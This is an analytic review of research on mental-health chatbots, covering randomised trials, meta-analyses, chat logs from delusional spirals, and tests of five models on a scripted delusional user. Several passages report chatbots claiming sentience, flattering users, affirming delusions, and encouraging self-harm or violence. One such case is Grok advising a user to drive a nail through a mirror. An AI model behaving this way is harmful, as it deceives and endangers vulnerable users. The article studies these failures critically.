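The Dartmouth team recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The team had trained Therabot on specially developed dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment.

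Therabot's users improved more than people on the waitlist in all three diagnostic groups, at both four and eight weeks. Among users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression and 31% in people with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in people at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, considers the results comparable to the best outpatient therapy, but the trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients.

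According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a Dartmouth research centre, 95% of the group interacted with the Therabot app, sending an average of 260 messages each over about six hours. Many started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Staff monitored the conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. If Therabot replied once to each message, it wrote about 26,000 replies, and staff corrected roughly one in 2,000. They made one correction for every eight users, so a product with a million similar users and no staff would leave about 120,000 such replies uncorrected. Michael Heinz, the first author, concluded that no generative chatbot is ready to work in mental health care without supervision.

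### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues tested whether a chatbot has to be built for therapy to help. One group used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which steers each conversation from a problem towards a small next step. A second group used ordinary ChatGPT and was told to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist. Both groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. A third group only filled in questionnaires and received access to ChatMind afterwards. The abstract describes all 185 recruits as randomised, but the analysis covers the 147 who were eligible and completed the first questionnaire.

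Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot (d = 0.47) and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot (d = 0.44). Both differences are smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale.

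ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by only 0.19 points on the PHQ-9, so the trial detected no advantage from the therapeutic design. One may still work better than the other, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 standard deviations in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 in ChatGPT's. Perhaps both chatbots helped because they got people to spend half an hour a week describing a problem, in which case writing in a notebook might have had the same effect.

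Many participants also dropped out. According to the text, 92 of the 147 completed the final survey, but a table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. People who liked AI more at the start were more likely to stay. The researchers recruited some participants through a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company, who may have been unusually willing users.

### How the comparison group changes the result

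Suppose people start a trial with an average depression score of 15 and a standard deviation of 6, and chatbot users finish with an average of 11, an improvement of 4 points. The invented scores below show how large the chatbot's effect appears against three comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Start | End | Chatbot's advantage | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist that gets worse | 15 | 16 | 5 points | 0.83 |
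| Waitlist that improves a little | 15 | 14 | 3 points | 0.50 |
| People who keep a journal | 15 | 12 | 1 point | 0.17 |

The chatbot users do equally well in every row, but the chatbot's measured effect depends on the comparison group. The effect is respectable against the middle waitlist, and against the journal it is so small that most trials would miss it. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to someone who would otherwise do nothing and the second to someone choosing between a chatbot and a notebook.

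Results are harder to interpret when the waitlist group gets worse. If a stressful event raises everyone's scores, random assignment ensures it affects both groups, and the whole 5 points is a real benefit. But if people get worse because they are disappointed to be waiting, or because they put off other ways of helping themselves, the trial exaggerates the chatbot's benefit.

### Kai and group therapy

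A much larger trial compared Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp and iMessage, with a waitlist and human-led therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues analysed 995 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, one third had access to Kai and another third attended weekly 90-minute sessions with a psychologist in groups of about 20.

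At the end, Kai's users scored about 2.2 points lower than either of the other groups on a 21-point anxiety scale. They were also less depressed than the waitlist, by 2.0 points on the PHQ-9, and reported better wellbeing than both groups. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ. A second report on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (July 2026), covers 977 students and gives the average anxiety scores:

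| Group | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 |

More than half of Kai's advantage thus came from rising anxiety in the other groups. Disappointment at having to wait is an unlikely cause, because anxiety rose just as much among students in group therapy. Something outside the trial probably affected everyone, perhaps the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. If so, Kai really did benefit its users by protecting them from that rise.

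Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety is less impressive because the sessions helped these students' anxiety no more than waiting did. The sessions did help with depression, but Kai's lead over them there was 0.65 points, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Students spent an average of 82 minutes a week with Kai, close to the length of one group session, but they could choose when to use it and did not have to share that time with 19 others.

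There are further reasons for caution. Students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. About 35% had dropped out by the follow-up three months later, when Kai still had an advantage in reducing anxiety. The lead author, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive (2026), although an independent assistant handled the random assignment. The July report describes the trial as preregistered but gives a registration date of 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began.

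Students who sent Kai more messages improved more, and the loneliest wrote about twice as many words as the least lonely. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students benefited because they used Kai more. But students may have kept writing to Kai because they were getting better. Heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but that correlation doesn't establish cause either.

### What the pooled trials show

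A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into a weighted average. Four from 2026 reach different answers, mainly because they pool different trials:

- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 people.
- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people.
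- Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, examined only university students and separated the trials by type of comparison group.
- Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, included 29 trials in adults who already had symptoms.

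In the table, a negative number means fewer symptoms with the chatbot, in units of standard deviation, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Comparison groups | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Books, usual care, waitlists | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Huang and colleagues | Mixed | −0.46 (−1.02 to 0.10) | Not pooled |
| Shao and colleagues | Waitlists or low-intensity materials | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
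| Shao and colleagues | Another chatbot | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | 0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) |
| Gong and colleagues | Mixed | −0.55 (−0.70 to −0.40) | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.14) |

Huang and colleagues' result for depression contains a contradiction. Its interval includes zero, yet the paper reports P = .01, which would normally count as clear evidence of an effect. A 95% interval that includes zero must have a P value above .05 if both come from the same calculation. The P value that belongs to this interval can be worked out. The interval extends 0.56 on either side of the estimate, and with 11 trials that distance is about 2.23 standard errors:

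- standard error: 0.56 / 2.23 ≈ 0.25
- test statistic: 0.46 / 0.25 ≈ 1.8
- P value: about .10

The interval and the P value probably conflict because the paper used a different method for each. The interval comes from the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, a cautious method that allows for the difficulty of estimating how much true effects vary when there are only a few trials. The P value probably comes from the ordinary method, which makes less allowance for this. Huang and colleagues conclude that the effect was not statistically significant, so the interval is the figure to rely on.

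One trial accounts for much of the interval's width. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) randomly assigned 70 students to Woebot or an e-book for two weeks. Huang and colleagues give it an effect size of −3.30, which would be extraordinary for any treatment of depression. The trial's own effect size was 0.44, according to *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. Huang and colleagues may have divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation, which would inflate d about fivefold in groups of this size.

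When Huang and colleagues corrected for small trials that found no benefit and may have gone unpublished, their average shrank to −0.13. But the correction is based on how lopsided the results are, and one extreme value in a small trial can make them lopsided. The true average could therefore be further from zero than −0.13.

The disagreement over anxiety is easier to understand. Yuan and colleagues point out that only one of their ten trials used exposure, a common treatment for anxiety in which patients gradually face what they fear. Shao and colleagues' more favourable figure includes the Kai trial. Kai's final scores work out to effects of about −0.48 for anxiety and −0.41 for depression compared with the waitlist. These are close to the pooled results, which may therefore largely reflect this one trial.

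Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain over active conversational controls, but this finding rests on only two British trials, published in 2014 and 2018, of a scripted problem-solving program called MYLO. The control group talked to ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program from the 1960s. MYLO did not clearly outperform ELIZA, and the intervals around the estimates are wide enough to include a substantial advantage for either program. The trials can't show whether a modern chatbot is better than a simple one, though they do show that a program with no understanding of its users can be hard to outperform.

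Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect when chatbots were compared with books (−0.53) than with waitlists (−0.19), the reverse of the pattern in the invented example. But the trials also differed in other ways. The waitlist comparisons included a trial in Malawi with 487 people, by far the largest of the ten, which found almost no effect. Gong and colleagues object that its participants did not need to have symptoms at the start, and people who are not depressed have little room to improve. Comparing groups within one trial avoids such differences between trials.

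Eight of Yuan and colleagues' ten trials tested chatbots that choose from prepared replies, and none tested Therabot or Kai, so the averages mostly describe an older technology. They support a modest short-term benefit for depression compared with little or no help. Gong and colleagues found that this benefit shrank from −0.55 to −0.32 at follow-up, and rated the certainty of their evidence as low or very low. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews and also found possible short-term benefits but few long-term studies.

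### AI journals

In an AI journal, the user writes about the day and the software answers with a summary, a question or a reflection. The sentence about the child at the window could easily come from such an app. The effects of these apps on mental health have been "scarcely investigated", according to *Monitoring students’ well-being through journal analysis*, the plan for a two-week study of 100 students in Germany. Researchers will randomly assign students to type or speak their entries, test how well software can predict wellbeing from those entries, and ask students which kinds of feedback they like. Because the groups differ only in whether they type or speak, the study can't show whether the feedback makes anybody feel better.

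The other evidence has similar gaps. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* reviews ten studies of AI in treatment or support. One of them, on AI-supported journaling, relied on users' ratings and had no formal comparison group. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence in Positive and Existential Psychiatry* lists AI journals among the tools tested in randomised trials and reports improvements in mental health overall. But that conclusion also covers chatbots and robots, so it does not show what AI adds to a journal.

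One small experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, compared a chatbot with a journal. Its 52 participants spent five minutes each evening for five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend, and another five days writing in a Word document, in random order. However, the experiment was about attitudes to AI, and the journal did not reply. Kai also writes its users a journal that summarises their conversations and insights, but every student in the Kai group had this feature, so the trial cannot isolate the journal's effect.

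Plain journaling can improve wellbeing, so an AI journaling app could get excellent results because its users write every day, even if the replies are useless. To isolate the effect of the replies, researchers could give everyone the same journal and randomly assign people to receive no reply, a standard question, or an AI reflection on their entry. They should measure mood and also ask participants what they now believe about their past, because an AI reflection might cheer people up and still leave some of them with a false childhood memory that came from the reply.

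### How trials record harm

The review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot, but many studies did not report adverse events at all.

Researchers often don't look for harm systematically. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* examined 37 studies of digital self-help for young people. Ten used wellbeing or symptom questionnaires to monitor adverse events, and five measured suicidal thoughts or other risks. Two relied on participants to report distress themselves. Three reported that no adverse events had occurred but didn't explain how they had checked.

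Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events in their trial, but none of their questionnaires asked about harm from the chatbot, and at least a third of participants never completed the final survey. Those who didn't might well have included people who felt worse after a conversation. Even if all 104 chatbot users had answered and none had reported harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%, by the same rule of thumb as for the UK trial.

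Therabot's staff found more problems partly because they read the conversations. A trial with 28 reported interventions and corrections may therefore be safer than one with none reported. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting all adverse events, including those the illness may have caused.

Symptom scales also don't measure several of the harms that vivid or memory-like replies could cause. A person can become less depressed while coming to depend on a chatbot or to believe something false about a parent. Trials should report how many people got clearly worse in each group.

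In August 2026 the German science news service idw published *Chatbots für die psychische Gesundheit*, whose headline announced that a new study shows risks. The study, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* by Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), is a review of existing publications. The researchers screened more than 3,100 and examined 119 in detail. They sorted the risks into five categories:

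- direct psychiatric dangers, such as those involving suicide
- effects on behaviour and relationships, such as emotional attachment
- effects on thinking and learning
- chatbot errors, such as misinformation
- wider problems, such as poor data protection

This review is useful for seeing what researchers worry about, but it doesn't measure how often any of it happens. A review like this can include many papers that discuss the same few cases, so the 119 publications shouldn't be counted as separate demonstrations of harm.

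### From one product to another

Therabot's results came from a combination of purpose-made training dialogues, screened patients, daily prompts and staff who corrected mistakes. Kai blocks requests for a diagnosis, and clinicians review conversations that its software flags. Its trial excluded students with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts. A general-purpose chatbot that comments on a user's childhood may share the underlying technology with these products, but little else. For similar reasons, regulators approve specific therapy products for specific uses.

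Kuta and colleagues' trial is the best evidence here that an ordinary chatbot can help without such a package. But only 60 people used ChatGPT, for three weeks, and nobody in the trial was receiving psychiatric treatment. It also took place before ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations, so later versions might help more or less.

Trials also measure the overall effect of weeks or months of conversation, not the effect of individual replies. Suppose a man exchanges 260 messages with a therapy chatbot, starts sleeping properly because of its advice, and recovers. If one reply told him that he used to wait at a window as a child, his recovery is not evidence that this claim was true or that it helped him.

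The lack of evidence that AI journals help users does not show that they cause harm. Researchers may have neglected them because the apps are new or because nobody funded a trial. Even a trial with 30 people in each group has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.4, roughly the average for depression in these reviews. Indirect evidence also suggests little short-term harm to most users, since plain journaling tends to help and a month of extra warmth made no measurable difference to wellbeing in the UK trial.

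How much evidence a user needs depends on what the chatbot would replace. The man with the window sentence doesn't need a clinical trial to justify ten minutes of reflection he enjoys, but he would need a good trial before cancelling a therapy appointment because the reflections seem to serve the same purpose.

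## Chat logs of people who were harmed, and tests of the models

Trials easily miss harm that is severe but rare, so researchers can instead read the chat logs of people who suffered it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who had been through a *delusional spiral*, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief that grows more elaborate.

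### Nineteen people, 391,562 messages

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers invited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them to upload their conversations. They received more logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. Some participants had already told their stories to journalists. All 19 logs contain signs of delusion because the researchers dropped those that did not.

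The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the logs include the model's name, it is usually GPT-4o (81%) and sometimes GPT-5 (12%). OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025.

Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine logs contained long discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A participant who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

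Many participants feared that "their" chatbot would disappear. One asked it for a message that would preserve its personality. It wrote a description of a "mythic, poetic, sensuous" being, which the participant pasted into one conversation after another. The pasted text worked like a saved memory, so each new conversation was likely to continue in the same voice. But the chatbot told the participant that the message had caused "emergent behavior", which made a predictable result look like evidence of a mind.

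### How the researchers coded the messages

The researchers could not read every message closely, so they wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. Gemini read each message with the three before it and scored how well it fitted a code on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match. By this method, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

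To check Gemini, the researchers coded 560 examples themselves, with three people to each example, and took the majority view. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and *Cohen's kappa* removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini found a match in 299 of the 560 examples, and the human majority found one in 191. Two coders who found matches at those rates would agree 48.9% of the time by chance. The observed agreement was 77.9%, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human coders agreed with one another only slightly more (0.61, on a version of kappa for several coders), so part of the difficulty lies in the codes themselves.

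Gemini's errors were mostly matches that human coders would not have counted. In the half of the 560 examples that were chosen at random, Gemini found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. The published percentages may therefore be about twice as high, on average across the codes, as human coders would have produced. Ten random examples per code are too few to correct the 15.5% or the 21.2% individually.

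The figure for sycophancy is also doubtful. Moore and colleagues put it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. They also counted as sycophantic every message in which the chatbot restated what the user had written, and these make up 36.3% of all chatbot messages. Good therapists also restate what people tell them, to show that they have listened. Two participants' logs contain 48% of the messages, so those two affect any overall percentage nearly as much as the other 17 combined.

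### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages preceded long stretches of further conversation. They fitted an equation of this form to the messages:

log(messages still to come) = a + b × (code present) + c × (position in the conversation)

"Code present" is 1 if the message matches the code and 0 otherwise. With natural logarithms, a b of 0.69 means twice as many further messages, since e^0.69 ≈ 2. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the conversation went on more than twice as long as after other messages. It went on more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Within three messages of a user's romantic remark, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient.

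According to the paper's abstract, such messages might either prolong conversations or result from heavy use, but its conclusion states that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". The data do not support the stronger claim. Participants presumably also asked ChatGPT practical questions, and those conversations tend to be short and unromantic. Someone already in love with a chatbot will also say so and keep writing. Researchers would have to vary the declarations at random to find out whether they prolong conversations. The UK trial randomly varied warmth, but it fixed how long people talked each day, so it could not measure the effect on length.

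Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give the share in which it encouraged violence as 33.3% in most places of their paper, but as 17% in one.

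These numbers come from 19 people. We can't use them to estimate how often chatbots harm their users, because people without delusions had no reason to send in their logs and many people with delusions never heard of the study. We also can't tell from them what caused the delusions, because the study had no diagnoses and no logs from similar people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well. If chatbots had claimed sentience just as often to those people, the claims would be a poor explanation of why these 19 became deluded.

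### How many users show signs of trouble

Companies can better estimate how common such conversations are, because they hold all their users' logs. Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), with no human reading the conversations. Each classifier had a language model answer one question, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with the heaviest users, who had each ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day.

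Most conversations were neutral or practical. Emotional cues were more common among the heavy users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so and to be upset by a change in its voice or personality. As in the randomised trial published alongside this study, heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, but neither analysis can show which came first.

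These results do not describe typical use in late 2026. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. The survey took place in November 2024, before ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of all active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied these rates to more than 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so adding the three numbers would count some people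 more than once.

Because these signs are so rare, small detection errors can greatly affect the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged three users in every 10,000, false alarms would make up more than 40% of the 0.07%. The software also misses some people. The yearly rate may be higher than the weekly one, because different people may show signs in different weeks. And some people have delusions whether or not they use a chatbot, so the estimates don't measure how many people's delusions ChatGPT made worse.

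OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of this kind. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis of Claude that found a comparable rate of severe "reality distortion potential", though with different definitions and methods. The latest figure concerns ordinary personal use. Faisal (2026) reports, in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, that the *New York Times* obtained a document in which OpenAI's researchers estimated that about 15% of conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which Moore and colleagues cite, classed only 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional support, advice or companionship. The gap may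 be due as much to how each company defined its categories as to any difference between their users.

### The same conversation with five models

The chatbot's contribution is hard to separate from the user's in a real log, because each responds to the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the user's messages themselves and sending them to several models.

A 2025 Stanford study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevent LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested how well models follow good practice as therapists. As Moore and colleagues summarise it, the models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and responded inappropriately in realistic therapy settings, for example by encouraging delusional thinking. They also cite an experiment in which people struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots'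 as more empathetic. Both results can be true because people can easily recognise a warm tone in a single reply but need some clinical knowledge to notice that the reply treats a delusion as true.

Nicholls and colleagues tested much longer conversations. In September 2025, one of them talked to an early version of GPT-5 while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness, and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for the simulation. The researchers based the story on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients.

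They then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a new message from Lee. For example, he wrote that he was in love with the chatbot, wanted to stop his medication or intended to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. The models treated Anima's earlier replies as their own. Human coders scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion and adding to it, and four kinds of safe behaviour, such as questioning it and suggesting outside help. The coders did not know which model had written each reply.

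| Model | Released | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 | Riskier |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 | Riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safer and slightly less risky |

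GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. With no history, it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after 116 turns it claimed to be "an emergent mind". Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more cautiously when given the same history, apparently because it contained more evidence that Lee was unwell. A single-message test can therefore overstate GPT-4o's safety and understate GPT-5.2's.

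Gemini's replies often aimed to protect Lee without questioning his delusion. Gemini urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but said this was because they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. That gives Lee a reason to take them only as long as he accepts Gemini's account of how the simulation works. Grok went along with Lee's delusion even without any conversation history. When he described a malevolent being in his mirror, it told him to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backwards. Grok may have treated the message as the start of a horror story, but its reply included no question to check whether Lee meant it as fiction.

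Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's models evidently improved within months, since the early GPT-5 helped build Lee's delusion in September and GPT-5.2 resisted it in December. But Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, both less than a month old when tested, scored no better than a GPT-4o from the previous year. That GPT-4o was the original version, not the unusually flattering one that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025.

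Risk had little to do with flattery or warmth. Praise was rare in all five models and did not consistently accompany risky behaviour. GPT-4o was the least warm model on average. Claude, with the full history, was the warmest, at 2.80 out of 3, and mostly used that warmth to persuade Lee to call somebody, although in one reply it assured him that "the ledger is real" before warning him against gathering followers. Emotionally resonant replies can be safe, and taking a delusion for granted can do harm even in a fairly cool reply.

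The study is also limited by its use of scripted users. Lee's next message never depended on what the model had just written, whereas a real user might argue, stop reading, or move to a chatbot that agrees. Scripted users cannot be harmed or recover, so the scores measure whether a reply resembles good practice, not whether it works. For example, Nicholls and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's warmth would make a correction easier to accept or strengthen the user's attachment. They also collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, though the stance was mostly the same when they repeated two of the combinations five times. They used the developers' interface, which can behave differently from the consumer apps.

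### What a profile of the user does to the answers

Lee's history was about a delusion, but most personalisation draws on more ordinary facts, such as a user's age, job and temperament. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested whether such facts make models more sycophantic. It compared each model's answers with and without a user profile, using 500 fictional profiles. The nine models were DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini judged which answer in each pair showed more of a given quality. If profiles made no difference, it would pick the personalised answer 50% of the time.

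On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was judged more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged or deferential 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. On 250 questions about whether the user had behaved badly, profiles again made answers more validating and hedged, but did not change how the models assigned blame. In debates, where Kelley and Riedl treat the model as a peer instead of an adviser, profiles made it more open to the user's opinion (70%). In a check with one model, basic demographic facts had such an effect, but irrelevant extra text did not.

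Kelley and Riedl interpret the result for personal advice as independence, because the models challenged how users had framed their problems. It might equally be a fault, since the personalised answers often reinterpreted the problem in terms of the user's traits, and these reinterpretations can be wrong. In the invented case, the man asks about a job and the reply turns to his childhood. GPT-4o-mini might well score that as a refusal to accept his framing, even though the window is a guess. The profiles were also random, so the traits used to explain a problem had no real connection with it.

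The researchers then had one copy of Qwen3 defend a position for ten rounds while another copy argued against it. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on. Giving it the opponent's profile did not clearly make it give way more, but it did give way more when the opponent also built arguments from invented personal experience. The same happened when the defender was supposed to support a user's long-term goal and the opponent pressed for something more immediately appealing. However, the invented experiences changed the arguments as well as the amount of personal information, so the personal stories may simply have been more persuasive. On factual questions, profiles did not systematically make models more sycophantic.

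### Detecting overreliance in companion chats

If software could recognise risky patterns early, a company might intervene before they led to harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do this, using conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They defined 14 user behaviours that can be part of emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. After removing transcripts that were only role-play, they coded 114 by hand.

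At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages, a concentration similar to that in OpenAI's data. The 63.2% is less alarming than it sounds because the list includes telling the chatbot about one's private life and treating it as a genuine companion. Users did the latter in 58 of the 114 transcripts. All 19 of Moore and colleagues' participants also treated their chatbots as persons, but this habit is common among people who show no sign of delusion, so it is a weak warning by itself.

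The coders found harm connected with the chatbot in 12 transcripts (10.5%). One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was heartbroken that it seemed not to be listening. Another user complained that the companion no longer sent poems and flowers. Both harms came from disappointed expectations, which earlier attentive replies had helped create. Some of the other examples are less convincing. One user remarked that talking to the chatbot had revealed how lonely they were, which could be a useful discovery.

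Nguyen and colleagues also report that overreliance and harm often occurred together. This is partly true by definition, because "emotional dependence" is one of their 14 behaviours and "dependency" is one of their harms.

For automatic detection, they tried three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, with various prompts. They measured performance by *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of such messages that the software flags):

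F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt reached an F1 of 0.70 or more. No combination detected any instance of the two rarest behaviours, returning compulsively and no longer needing to talk to other people, which are among the most worrying. The researchers picked the best of many combinations on the same messages they used to report the scores, so the scores are somewhat higher than they would be on new conversations.

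Precision in real use would be much lower. In the test sets, one message in five showed the behaviour. Letting the chatbot judge emotionally important matters, for instance, had an F1 of 0.93 but occurred in only 87 of 12,726 user messages, or 0.68%. Suppose that precision and recall were both 93% in the test. For every 100 real cases and 400 other messages, the software would then flag 93 real cases and 7 others, a false alarm rate of 1.75%. Among 10,000 ordinary messages:

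- real cases flagged: 68 × 0.93 ≈ 63
- false alarms: 9,932 × 0.0175 ≈ 174
- precision: 63 / (63 + 174) ≈ 27%

Nearly three in four flags would be wrong. The true error rate might be lower, because half of the other messages in the test sets were deliberately difficult ones that showed a different behaviour on the list. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that software look for recurring patterns and that a company respond gently at first, for example by having the chatbot ask what the user thinks before it offers an opinion. They did not test whether this helps.

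### Repairs and their measured effect

OpenAI has published the most detailed results on repairs. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations. That October, it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote model answers and rated replies. It estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% rarer in real conversations about severe mental health symptoms or suicide, and about 80% rarer in those about emotional reliance. It also ran difficult test conversations:

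| Topic | Replies meeting OpenAI's standards, earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Clinicians' finding: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

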